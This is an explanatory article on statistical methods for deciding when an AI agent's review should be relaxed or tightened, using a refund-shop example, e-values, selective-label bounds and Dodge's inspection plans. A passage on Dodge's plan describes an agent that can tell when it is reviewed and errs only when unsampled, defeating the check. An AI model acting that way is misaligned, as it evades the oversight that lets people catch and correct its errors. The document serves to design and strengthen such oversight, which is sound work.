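Suppose staff reviewed a quarter of past warranty claims, and these claims will rise from 10% of the work to 50%. Each old warranty verdict then gets a weight of 5 × 4 = 20, with the 5 correcting for the larger share of claims and the 4 for the missing reviews. In tests on intensive-care records, a doubly robust version of this method tracked a model's true performance more closely than methods that corrected only for the missing labels or only for the change in patients. The method assumes that the recorded features explain which cases got labels, and that cases with the same features go wrong as often as before. Neither assumption can be tested with the available data, and the second will often fail when the model behind the agent changes.

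A new agent is harder to judge from past records because it makes different proposals. A verdict on the old agent's 45-dollar refund doesn't show whether a 60-dollar refund from the new agent would be right. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies the related problem of comparing language models when users chose which one to use. Someone who likes short answers may pick a terse model and also rate it generously, so differences in average ratings partly reflect differences between the users.

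Their solution combines a small randomised experiment with replay. The experiment assigns models at random and yields an unbiased rule for scoring an output in its context. Replay runs each candidate model on stored requests to see what it would have produced. If r(x, m) is the expected score of output m in context x, the value of model a in that context is

$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \text{replay}(x,a)}\bigl[r(x,m)\bigr]$$

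Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replay together are enough. The large log of ordinary use only makes the estimate more precise. They compared six ways of using the data, and none was best in every case. The result covers only candidates that were in the experiment and outputs similar to those it contained. It also assumes a single round, in which a model answers once and nothing it does changes its next input.

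Off-policy methods can also evaluate a single type of decision an agent makes. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) used 280 rated turns from seven students to compare rules for when an LLM health coach should use tools such as web search. The analysis weighted each turn by the new rule's probability of making the logged choice, divided by the old rule's probability of making it. The old probabilities had to be reconstructed with a model, so the weights were estimates. The analysis capped them at 50.

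Always using a tool got the highest combined score, 0.304, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.524. Never using one got 0.044. But before weighting by user group, both components of the score slightly favoured never using a tool. Always using one also looked harmful for users with low health literacy and high self-confidence. There were only seven users in total, so that group can't be more than a few people.

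### What a fixed threshold hides

Suppose the shop considers a new risk model instead of a new threshold. Compared with the current gate, it would route last month's refunds like this:

| | New gate would review | New gate would run |
|---|---|---|
| Old gate reviewed | 900 | 3,100, of which 62 are wrong |
| Old gate ran | 1,500, errors unknown | 4,500, errors unknown |

The new gate is wider, since 7,600 refunds would run unreviewed instead of 6,000. Dropping review of the 3,100 refunds saves 4,133 dollars of staff time and costs 2,790 dollars in errors. Reviewing the extra 1,500 costs 2,000 dollars. The shop therefore loses 657 dollars a month before counting any errors staff catch among those 1,500. They would need to catch at least 15, or 1%, to cover that loss.

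The log can't show whether they would, because the review probability was zero for all 1,500. The inverse-probability and self-normalised estimates therefore have no weights to use, and the doubly robust estimate loses its correction, leaving only the model's prediction.

That prediction is an extrapolation from the error rates at higher scores, which are 14% above 0.6 and 2% between 0.3 and 0.6. If the rate falls by the same factor again, it is about 0.3% for scores below 0.3. A straight line would put it at zero, and a curve that rises again for the small claims that fraudsters prefer could put it at 8%. All three curves fit the verdicts equally well, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the new gate is worth having.

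Lenders have the same problem on a larger scale. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) analysed 390,644 loan applications to LendingClub from 2012. In 180,903 of them, the applicant's recorded credit score was below the company's minimum of 660, and none of those applicants got a loan. Any estimate of how often they would have defaulted comes from a model fitted to borrowers with higher scores.

Sometimes the missing labels don't matter. If the new gate sent staff only 100 low-score refunds instead of 1,500, it would save at least 1,210 dollars a month even if all 100 were right. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove a more general result of this kind for rules that affect two groups of people. Their method can sometimes show, without assuming anything about the missing labels, that an existing rule is not the best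 available trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It then constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. This works for one measure of accuracy and one of fairness. For other measures, they assume overlap and labels that are missing at random, and these assumptions rule out a fixed threshold. The work is theoretical so far, and applications are still in development.

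### Looking just past the threshold

A refund that scores 0.29 is probably much like one that scores 0.31. If the shop traces the outcomes of refunds on both sides of 0.3, any jump in losses at 0.3 shows how much loss review prevents there. Economists call this a regression discontinuity. It works only if refunds just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike, and they won't be if customers learn where the threshold is and keep their claims just under it. It also measures the effect of review only at 0.3, but many of the 1,500 refunds score far lower.

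To go further, the shop has to assume how fast the error rate can change with the score. Suppose 4% of the refunds scored just above 0.3 that the new model would also flag are wrong, and the rate changes by at most one percentage point for every 0.1 of score. Then the rate is between 3.5% and 4.5% at a score of 0.25, between 2% and 6% at 0.1, and between 1% and 7% at zero. All of these rates are at least the 1% that the new gate needs. But if the rate can change twice as fast, the range at 0.1 is 0% to 8%, and the shop can't tell whether the rate there reaches 1%.

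*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) turns such ranges into a method for choosing a rule. The method picks the candidate rule with the best worst case, and it departs from the old rule only where the new decision is better throughout the range. In a simulated example, the old rule acted at scores of 10 and above, although acting at every score would have been best. The method lowered the cut-off to 4, which improved results by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best rule. If the assumption about the rate of change is true and there is enough data, the new rule can't do worse than the old one.

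They applied the method to 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a fixed formula scores each arrestee's risk. When they gave new violent crimes a low enough weight, the method could safely flag fewer people as dangerous. At a high weight, it kept the existing formula. It also kept the existing recommendations on cash bail, because the data were too noisy to support a change. A company using the method on an agent's records should expect it to keep the existing rule quite often, especially where errors do serious harm.

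The bail data included outcomes for people treated under the old rule, but the shop never traced the outcomes of its unreviewed refunds. It therefore doesn't even know how well the old rule worked below 0.3.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

Reviewers often treat similar cases differently, so one reviewer's approvals can show how some of the cases another reviewer refused might have turned out. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which uses these differences and requires that cases reach reviewers at random.

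Suppose the shop wants to know whether an automated checker could replace its staff. The most lenient reviewer approved 990 of 1,000 refunds, and a stricter colleague approved 920 of another 1,000. The checker ranks the 990 approved refunds by risk and rejects the riskiest 70. The shop paid the remaining 920, so it can find out how many were wrong. If 10 were wrong, compared with 18 of the colleague's 920, the checker made fewer mistakes at the same approval rate. This comparison assumes the checker would also have rejected the 10 refunds that the lenient reviewer rejected, which matters little when there are so few.

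The shop can't use contraction to test a checker that approves more than 99% of refunds, because it has no outcomes for refunds that even its most lenient reviewer rejected. It can use contraction to compare an automated reviewer with human ones, but not to fully evaluate a rule that approves everything.

D'Amour points out that using only the most lenient reviewer also wastes information. When cases are randomly assigned to two decision processes, the lenient one may reveal more bad outcomes and the stricter one more good outcomes. Combining the two gives narrower bounds on how an automated system would perform.

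Random assignment can also fill in missing verdicts. Suppose two teams handle refunds, with review thresholds of 0.3 and 0.2, and the software assigns customers to teams at random. A refund that scores 0.25 has a 50% chance of review, so scores between 0.2 and 0.3 have overlap. The team is an instrumental variable, something that affects whether an action gets reviewed but not whether it is wrong.

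If the teams choose cases by judgment instead of a threshold, the shop can still calculate bounds. For a given kind of refund and each team z, the error rate e satisfies

$$\max_z P(\text{reviewed and wrong} \mid z) \;\le\; e \;\le\; \min_z \bigl[P(\text{reviewed and wrong} \mid z) + P(\text{not reviewed} \mid z)\bigr]$$

Suppose one team reviews 30% of these refunds and finds errors in 4% of the total, while the other reviews 80% and finds errors in 3% of the total. The first team's records are consistent with any error rate from 4% to 74%, and the second team's with any from 3% to 23%. Together, the records narrow the range to between 4% and 23%.

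Getting a single number requires more assumptions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers (2023)* formally analyses what such comparisons can establish. A common assumption is that a strict reviewer checks everything a lenient one checks, and more. Rambachan and colleagues consider this particularly unlikely when the variation comes from randomly assigned reviewers. For example, one employee may be stricter about warranty claims while another is stricter about lost parcels.

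A team whose reviewers share a queue could use these methods, but someone who approves their own coding agent's actions can't, because no other reviewer could have received the same request.

### How different could the hidden cases be?

Even when there is overlap, reviewed and unreviewed actions that look the same in the log may differ. Rambachan and colleagues limit that difference instead of assuming it is zero. If $\mu_1$ is the error rate among reviewed actions with features x, $\pi_0$ is the share of such actions that nobody reviewed, and δ is how much higher the error rate is among those, then

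$$e(x) = \mu_1(x) + \pi_0(x)\,\delta(x)$$

The analyst chooses limits for δ, for example that the hidden error rate is between half and twice the observed one, and reports the resulting range. The breakdown point is the smallest hidden difference that would change the conclusion. If staff reviewed half of a class and found 2% wrong, the overall error rate reaches the 3% break-even only if 4% of the unreviewed half are wrong. A manager can then judge whether the error rate in the unreviewed half could plausibly be double the observed rate.

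This method can mislead if the limits are badly chosen. In the earlier example of staff who chose refunds after reading customers' emails, 10.9% of the reviewed refunds were wrong, but only 0.9% of the rest. Assuming that the unreviewed refunds had between half and twice the reviewed error rate would put the overall rate between 6% and 21%, but the true rate was 2%. Nothing in the log would show that the two rates differed twelvefold. The method also doesn't replace overlap, because below a fixed threshold there is no observed error rate to multiply.

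Mansouri extends such bounds to the worst losses, which matter when one wrong refund can cost 1,500 dollars. The measure is conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in a chosen worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. A factor Γ limits how far the odds of an error can differ between hidden and observed cases. If the observed error rate is p, the hidden rate lies between

$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}$$

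With p at 2% and Γ at 3, that is between 0.7% and 5.8%.

*Hidden Tails* also calculates which missing labels are worth getting. For a fixed loss cut-off, a label's value is the width of this range times how much the answer would change the loss above the cut-off, divided by the cost of getting the label. Suppose the cut-off is 100 dollars. A 45-dollar refund can't produce a loss above that, so reviewing it has no value for this purpose, however uncertain the answer is. For a 1,500-dollar refund, the answer changes the loss above the cut-off by 1,400 dollars.

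To test this, Mansouri took loans whose repayment was known and hid the outcomes of about 55% of them, in 20 ways. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in order of value removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when the same number were recovered at random. With Γ set to 1, which assumes there are no hidden differences, the method ranked all 120 pairs of models but got 16 wrong. With Γ at its true value of 3 and the worst 5% of losses, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left the other 23 undecided.

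A forecast with no ambiguity can still be poor on average. For example, a forecast that gives every borrower a 50% chance of default has no ambiguity because its error is the same whether or not the borrower defaults. The buying rule also depends on the chosen Γ, whereas a random sample of the missing labels would measure the hidden error rate without needing Γ. A shop worried about a few large refunds could use both the buying rule and a random sample.

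### Why long sessions break the weights

A refund is one decision, but a coding agent may take 50 steps in a session, and a rejected step changes everything after it. Suppose a gate reviews each step with a probability of 20%, and the team wants to know how sessions would go with no review at all. The chance that a logged session had no review is $0.8^{50}$, or about 1 in 70,000. The team would need to log about 70,000 sessions to expect even one with no review, and the estimate would weight that one as if it were 70,000 sessions.

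The team could also use sessions in which the reviewer approved every step, if an approval has no effect on what the agent does next. But that leaves out the sessions with a rejection, which are the most likely to have gone wrong without review. It would be better to make one random draw per session, as Stripe did for checkout sessions, to decide whether the whole session runs without review. If half of the sessions run without review, each of those has a weight of 2, however long it is. The team must be willing to accept whatever happens in them.

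For a new agent, the weights are worse. The weight of a session is the product of the ratios between the new agent's and the old agent's probabilities for each logged action:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step t and $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen so far. A session with 50 logged actions gets a weight of about 9,100 if the new agent is 20% more likely to take each one, and about 0.00001 if it is 20% less likely. With weights this uneven, the estimate depends almost entirely on one or two sessions.

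*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured these ratios on four sets of agent tasks, including web shopping and household chores in a text game, and found that they spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The paper then tested whether the standard estimators could rank versions of an agent that differed in how often they took random actions. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and −1 a reversed one. Averaged over six tests, the correlation was −0.61 for inverse-probability weighting, −0.15 for the doubly robust method and +0.48 for the self-normalised method. Some of the self-normalised method's good results came from rounding errors.

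Their alternative is a world model, which learns from the old log how the environment responds and then lets the new agent act in a simulation of it. It averaged +0.82. That is encouraging, but each test had only five or ten versions of an agent, and random actions are an easy kind of fault to rank. Liu and colleagues also caution that the predicted scores can be inaccurate even when the ranking is correct, which matters to a shop that has to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one.

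### Running the new gate in shadow

A new gate runs in shadow when it decides on every live action but only the old gate's decisions take effect. If the log contains everything the new gate needs, the team can make the same comparison between the gates by replaying old records, which D'Amour calls backtesting. Shadow running helps when the new gate needs information that nobody logged, or when the work has changed since the records were made. It also shows whether the new gate is fast enough and how many actions it would send to people. Pinterest did this kind of test when it ran two models side by side for three weeks.

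The two gates' costs differ only because of the actions they treat differently. In the table above, staff have already reviewed the 3,100 refunds that the new gate would free, so the shop can use its extra reviews on the 1,500 that only the new gate would stop. Reviewing a random 150 of these would cost 200 dollars. If staff found 6 errors, the shop could rule out error rates below about 1.7%, which is above the new gate's break-even rate of 1%, without assuming anything about the shape of a curve.

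*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that this kind of comparison can also count against automation. In a trial in Dane County, a formula produced a bail recommendation for every case, and a judge saw it in a random share of them. When the judge decided without seeing it, the judge and the formula disagreed in 30.1% of cases. The formula was harsher in 20.7% of cases, and because the judge had released those people without cash bail, the court learned what happened. The outcome of a lenient decision was unknown only in the other 9.4%. The earlier equation for the width of the bounds then gives a range of about 19 percentage points if both kinds of error count equally.

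That was narrow enough to conclude, without putting the formula in charge, that replacing the judge with it would have led to more misclassification, both for missed court dates and for new violent crime. This was largely because the formula would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it.

A shadow test can't show how people would react to the new rule. If the rule would let small warranty claims through unchecked, fraudsters can't discover this during the test, because staff are still checking those claims. The test also can't show whether staff would review more carefully if they had fewer cases.

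Testing a new agent in shadow mode has a further problem, because nobody carries out the agent's actions. Suppose it proposes to delete a temporary folder and then rebuild the project. The folder is still there at the second step, so from then on the test measures how the agent behaves when its commands don't work. The team can give the agent a copy of the project to work in, but no colleagues are editing the same files there, and nobody replies to emails the agent sends from it.

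## How should repeated checks decide when autonomy widens or shrinks?

Suppose the shop reviews 100 randomly drawn refunds a week in some class and frees the class after the first week without an error. By the rule of three, 100 clean reviews support the claim that fewer than 3% of the refunds are wrong, and below about 3% skipping review pays off. But if exactly 3% are wrong, each week still has a 4.8% chance of being clean. The chance of at least one clean week in ten is

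$$1-\bigl(1-0.97^{100}\bigr)^{10} \approx 39\%$$

Each weekly sample is fair. The error comes from giving the class ten chances and acting on the luckiest.

Pooling all the reviews so far reduces the false positives that repeated checks cause, but not enough. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's finding that ten looks at a clinical trial's accumulating data raise a 5% chance of a false positive to nearly 20%. His remedy was to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. With ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% keeps the overall chance at 5%. The shop's weekly samples are separate, so it would need a threshold of about 0.5% per look, or 174 clean reviews in one week instead of 100.

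People check results early because it seems harmless. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. A dashboard makes early checks even easier. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every case, up to 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

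### Picking the classes with the best records

A manager can make a similar mistake by checking many classes just once. Suppose the shop has 50 classes of refund, the agent gets 2% wrong in each, and staff review 100 refunds per class. The chance of a clean record is 0.98^100, or 13%, so about seven classes will show no errors. If the manager then lets the agent handle those seven without review, it will still get 2% of those refunds wrong.

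At 2% the shop still saves money. If the true rate were 3% everywhere, two or three classes would have clean records, and the manager could not tell those classes from good ones.

The simplest remedy is to choose the classes using one set of reviews and judge them using a new set. In 100 new reviews of each of the seven classes, staff would find about 14 errors in total, and probably only one class would again be without errors. The new reviews give an unbiased estimate of the error rate because luck in the old reviews doesn't carry over.

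The shop can also make the test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false pass by the number of classes, so with 50 classes, 5% becomes 0.1% for each. A class then needs 227 clean reviews, instead of 99, to show an error rate below 3%. If the manager first picks seven classes and tests only those on fresh data, 163 clean reviews per class are enough. Holm's method is a little less strict, testing the best record at 5%/50, the next at 5%/49, and so on until one fails.

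These corrections don't fix dependence between cases. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, they wrongly found at least one agent better than another in 18.8% of runs. Applying Holm's method to whole repositories reduced this to 3.5%.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

A shop that wants to look whenever it likes needs a different kind of test. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as betting. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the claim under test is true:

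$$E \ge 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[E] \le 1$$

It is like the payout of a one-dollar bet at fair or unfavourable odds. If the claim is true, nobody can expect to profit by betting against it, so a large payout is evidence that the claim is false. An e-process is a running e-value that keeps this property whenever the gambler stops. Ville's inequality then gives

$$P(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time } t) \le \alpha$$

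With α at 5%, the e-value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the claim is true. If the chance were higher, a gambler who started with one dollar and quit on reaching 20 would end with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 dollar on average. No sequence of fair bets allows that, however the gambler decides when to stop.

In the refund example, the manager's class consists mostly of lost-parcel refunds, 1% of them wrong. Let the claim under test be that at least 3% are wrong, and let the shop bet that the rate is really 1%. Each review multiplies the e-value by the ratio of the two probabilities:

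- A right refund multiplies it by 0.99/0.97, or 1.0206.
- A wrong refund multiplies it by 0.01/0.03, or one third.

If exactly 3% are wrong, the average factor is 0.97 × 1.0206 + 0.03 × 1/3 = 1, and it is lower if more are wrong, so the bet is never favourable while the claim is true. One possible sequence looks like this:

| Reviews so far | Errors so far | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2.8 |
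| 100 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 1 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 250 | 2 | 17.5 |
| 257 | 2 | 20.2 |

The class passes at review 257, which takes about three days to reach while staff still review all 2,700 lost-parcel refunds a month. The manager may check after every refund, stop early or carry on for another week without invalidating the result.

A pass takes more evidence than it would with a single planned look. A class with no errors needs 147 reviews instead of 99, and each error adds about 54. The result also depends on the bet. If the true rate is 1%, a bet on 1% takes 325 reviews on average to pass. If the true rate is 2%, that bet has only about a 60% chance of ever reaching 20, whereas a bet on 2% would reach it after roughly 1,500 reviews on average. The shop can put half its dollar on each bet, as long as it chooses the shares before it sees the data, because an average of e-values is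 also an e-value.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. It is a series of intervals $C_t$ that, with probability at least 1 − α, contain the true value θ at every look:

$$P(\theta \in C_t \text{ for all } t) \ge 1-\alpha$$

To build a confidence sequence, the shop tests each possible error rate and keeps the rates whose e-values are still below 20. If it spreads its bets evenly over rates from 0% to 10%, the upper limit on the error rate is 3.7% after 150 clean reviews, compared with 2.0% for a single look. After 500 clean reviews, it is 1.4%, compared with 0.6% for a single look. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation, a confidence sequence contained the true value at every look in 99.5% of the audits.

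An auditor can also stop as soon as such an interval is narrow enough. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses confidence sequences this way to audit the labels in a dataset. For one of its datasets, a standard bound with a sample size fixed in advance would require 4,154 reviews, about an eighth of the records, to measure the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points.

### Testing for a pass and a failure at once

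The lost-parcel test can only end in a pass, so a bad class would stay under test forever. The shop can add a second bet, against the claim that fewer than 3% are wrong, using 6% as the alternative. Each wrong refund doubles this bet's e-value, and each right one multiplies it by 0.94/0.97, or 0.969. The class passes if the first bet's e-value reaches 20 and fails if the second's does. Warranty refunds, 11% of which are wrong, would fail after about 62 reviews on average. Only one of the two claims can be true, so the shop doesn't have to raise the threshold to account for running two tests.

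Tests of this kind can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, which also has two boundaries, to an agent that should pass 90% of its tasks. A fixed-sample test needs about 109 trials to detect a fall to 80%. The sequential test needs about 52 on average if the agent still passes 90%. If the agent has got worse, Wald's formula gives an average of about 54, so the paper's figure of 34 looks like a mistake.

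Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, extend dual testing to auditors who go looking for trouble. An auditor who suspects one kind of case will review more of it, so the reviews no longer represent the agent's average work. The paper therefore tests two other claims:

- The model's claim is that no sizeable group of cases, for example 5% or more of the total, has an accuracy below a chosen threshold.
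- The auditor's claim is that their search will settle on such a group within a budget of m reviews.

At each step the auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the group's accuracy is below the threshold. If the value of this bet reaches 20 at any point, the system fails the audit. A second bet, against the auditor's claim, starts at review m, and the system passes if that bet reaches 20. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before review m, because the auditor might still find a group below the threshold until then.

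The first test used science questions and a simulated system that was worse at chemistry, with each method run 100 times. An auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 reviews to prove it. Adaptive auditors, who learned from earlier answers, found it much more often than auditors with a plan fixed in advance. In the second test, a language model extracted 28 kinds of social information from clinical notes. It agreed with people 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

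The weaker auditors often passed systems that had a weakness. Those passes were formally correct because they rejected only the claim that this particular auditor would find a problem. A pass shows that the system is sound everywhere only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that exists, and even then only in the limit of a large budget. For the shop, finding a problem is therefore more useful evidence than a pass. Staff who suspect a problem with warranty claims on one new product can prove it quickly, but if staff who don't know where to look find nothing, that is weak support for expanding the agent's autonomy.

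### Dodge's plan of 1943

In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan for deciding when to relax inspection on a production line and when to tighten it again. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes the plan and its many successors. The inspector checks every item until i items in a row pass, and then checks only a random fraction f. After the first defect in that sample, the inspector returns to checking every item.

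If each item is defective with probability p, a spell of full inspection lasts u items on average and a spell of sampling lasts v:

$$u = \frac{1-(1-p)^i}{p\,(1-p)^i}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{fp}$$

The inspector checks all u items but only a fraction f of the v items, so the average fraction inspected is

$$F = \frac{u+fv}{u+v} = \frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

Suppose the shop uses this plan for the manager's class, with i at 100 and f at 5%, and holds each sampled refund until staff have checked it:

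| True error rate | Share of refunds reviewed | Wrong refunds paid, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 3% | 53% | 1.4% |
| 6% | 96% | 0.2% |

The last column never rises above 1.5%, whatever the error rate, because a worse agent gets more review. At a 2% error rate, the plan costs the shop about 370 dollars a month more than leaving the class unreviewed, but at 6% it saves more than 3,900 dollars a month. If the rate jumps to 6% during a period of sampling, full review returns after about 333 refunds, or just over three days. By then the shop has paid about 19 wrong refunds.

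The drawback is that one error ends the sampling. At 2%, the shop would return to full review about every 1,000 sampling-phase refunds, although nothing had changed. One of Dodge's later versions goes back only if a second defect turns up within the next k sampled items. Multi-level plans, which date from 1955, look even more like staged autonomy. Each time i items in a row pass, they reduce the fraction inspected by one step, for example to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth. After a defect they go back one step, or in a stricter version all the way to full inspection.

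Dodge's formula assumes what statisticians call control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant probability of a defect and independence between items. An agent can violate both if an update makes it worse or one bug spoils hundreds of refunds. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without control the plan still limits the share of defects that get through, but at a different level:

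$$\frac{1/f-1}{1/f+i}$$

For the shop this limit is 19/120, or 15.8%, instead of 1.5%. A process reaches it by getting all 100 refunds right in each full review and every refund wrong during sampling. On average, 19 wrong refunds get through before staff sample one. Hryniewicz cites a description of this case as an "evil demon" that outsmarts the inspector, and calls the conditions hardly realistic for a factory. They are somewhat more realistic for an agent that can tell when someone is reviewing it, or for fraudsters who notice when claims start to go through instantly.

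The plan also assumes that inspectors catch every defect. If the shop's staff catch only half of the wrong refunds they review, they measure a 6% error rate as 3%. They then review 53% of refunds instead of 96%, and 4.4% of all refunds are still wrong after review instead of 0.2%.

The threshold method of Gibbs and colleagues, which kept a permanent spot check on confident decisions, needs no assumption of control. But with the shop's 230 errors a month and the settings used earlier, it guarantees only that the share of errors that escape review will be within 17 percentage points of the target after one month, and within 1.4 points after a year. In the basic version, only errors move the threshold, so an agent that never made one would never gain autonomy. A refined version can avoid this by recalibrating the confidence scores as reviews come in.

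### How often would a promotion rule pass a poor agent?

The promotion rule of Weber and Taneja requires a correction rate below a fixed ceiling and below the rate of three windows earlier. They don't give a window size or a ceiling, so the earlier example used 100 outputs and 5%. With those values, and a manager who always signs, it is possible to calculate how often the rule would promote an agent whose true correction rate never changes:

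| True correction rate | Passes a single check | Passes at least one of ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 99.9% |
| 6% | 32% | 99% |
| 8% | 16% | 85% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 44% |
| 12% | 1.5% | 14% |

An agent that needs correction twice as often as the ceiling allows has a 44% chance of promotion within ten windows. Most of that chance comes from repeated checks, since a single check would promote the agent only 5.5% of the time.

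Requiring improvement makes the rule worse at telling good agents from mediocre ones. With the ceiling alone, an agent at 2% would pass a single check 98% of the time, and an agent at 6% would pass 44% of the time. With both conditions, they would pass 40% and 32% of the time. The gap narrows because a good agent has little room to improve, while a mediocre agent often has a bad window followed by a lucky one.

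Careless review weakens the rule further. If reviewers correct only half of the bad outputs, an agent with a true error rate of 10% has a correction rate of 5% and passes 38% of single checks, almost as often as the agent in the top row.

Larger windows would fix much of this. With 400 outputs per window, an agent at 10% would pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 checks. Replacing the improvement condition with a sequential test against the ceiling would also limit the chance of a false promotion over any number of checks.

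Weber and Taneja's automatic demotion is a safeguard, but it relies on the same correction rate, which could stay low in the highest autonomy state because nobody is reading the outputs. Automatic demotion would need random audits to work as intended.

### When should autonomy shrink?

Missing a needed withdrawal costs more than making a needless one. Bringing back review wastes about 1,300 dollars a month if the manager's class is still at 2%, while leaving the class unreviewed loses 4,100 if it has risen to 6%. The shop should therefore withdraw autonomy on weaker evidence than it requires to grant it. Withdrawal also improves the evidence, because full review of the class produces about 100 verdicts a day.

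But using the same cut-off in both directions would make the gate flip back and forth. Suppose the shop audits 150 refunds a month, frees the class after four errors or fewer, and withdraws that autonomy after five or more. At a steady 2% error rate, it would withdraw autonomy in 18% of months even though nothing had changed. With the alarm at seven errors, as before, this falls to 3%. The shop can then require a full sequential test before it frees the class again. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the history it relies on must be kept in protected storage, where the governed agent can't supply or alter it.

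Some triggers shouldn't wait for statistics. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), which turns an agent's repeated tasks into fixed routines, lists four reasons to withdraw a routine:

- A built-in check fails.
- Shadow runs keep giving different results from the routine.
- A detector finds that checks are failing at an unusual rate.
- A person revokes the permission.

None of these requires authorisation, because they all reduce autonomy. *Making Agents More Consistent* also sets the budget for its shadow runs as a percentage of what the routines save, so monitoring can't use more than the autonomy saves. *Soei* proposes automatic demotion when a measure passes its limit in a replay of old tasks or in live use, for example when a model upgrade leaves more code changes unverified.

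A slow decline does need a statistical test, but a long good record can delay detection. The shop's second bet grows when refunds are wrong, so after 1,000 audits at a 2% error rate, with 20 errors, its e-value has shrunk to less than a ten-millionth. If the error rate then rises to 6%, the bet must first recover that loss, so it needs about 1,650 more audits, or 11 months at 150 a month. A new bet would need about 250, or less than two months.

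So the shop should start a new bet regularly, such as every month, and withdraw autonomy when any bet reaches 20. While the error rate stays below 3%, each bet has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so monthly bets will raise at most one false alarm every 20 months on average. Zhou and colleagues use a related method that splits a single dollar over many possible starting times, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5% but leaves less money for later bets. Hryniewicz describes a similar tool from factories, the cumulative sum, which adds up evidence of a decline and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative, so that good months can't offset later bad ones.

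### What if the outcome arrives weeks later?

Wrong refunds take longer to confirm than right ones, so if the shop updates its e-value whenever staff finish a review, the class can pass before staff confirm the errors.

Counting unfinished reviews as errors would be safe, but it can sharply lower the e-value. After 147 correct refunds, the lost-parcel test has an e-value of 20.1, and counting three unfinished reviews as errors would reduce it to 0.7. It is usually better to update the e-value in the order in which the software drew the refunds and wait at the first one still under review. When considering whether to withdraw autonomy, the shop can act on errors as they arrive, since a needless withdrawal does little damage.

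Delay also weakens any plan that relies on a quick return to review. At 100 refunds a day and a three-week wait, another 2,100 refunds go out before the first bad one is discovered. At a 6% error rate, about 126 of those are wrong. The shop can have staff quickly judge refunds the same day and use those verdicts to decide when to withdraw autonomy, then use the slower outcome checks to decide when to expand it.

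### When does a new version restart the count?

A confidence sequence assumes that the quantity it estimates stays the same. Ameur and colleagues say their guarantee holds for one frozen agent on independently drawn tasks, not across updates. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that propose changes to their own prompts and tools, recommends freezing each version and recording its digital fingerprint before drawing the audit sample.

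Strictly, then, any change to the model, the prompt or the tools restarts the count. This is practical for a busy class. Lost-parcel refunds need 325 reviews on average to pass, which takes less than four days of full review. Auditing 5% of cases would give only 135 reviews a month, so the test would take more than two months and an agent updated monthly would never finish it.

After a small change, the shop can keep the class free and check it more heavily for a short time. Staff could review the first 150 refunds after an update, which takes a day and a half and costs 200 dollars. If seven errors trigger the alarm, they would have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate to 6%, the same chance as from a month of ordinary audits. A new model or a new tool is a stronger reason to restart completely, because the new errors may not resemble the old ones.

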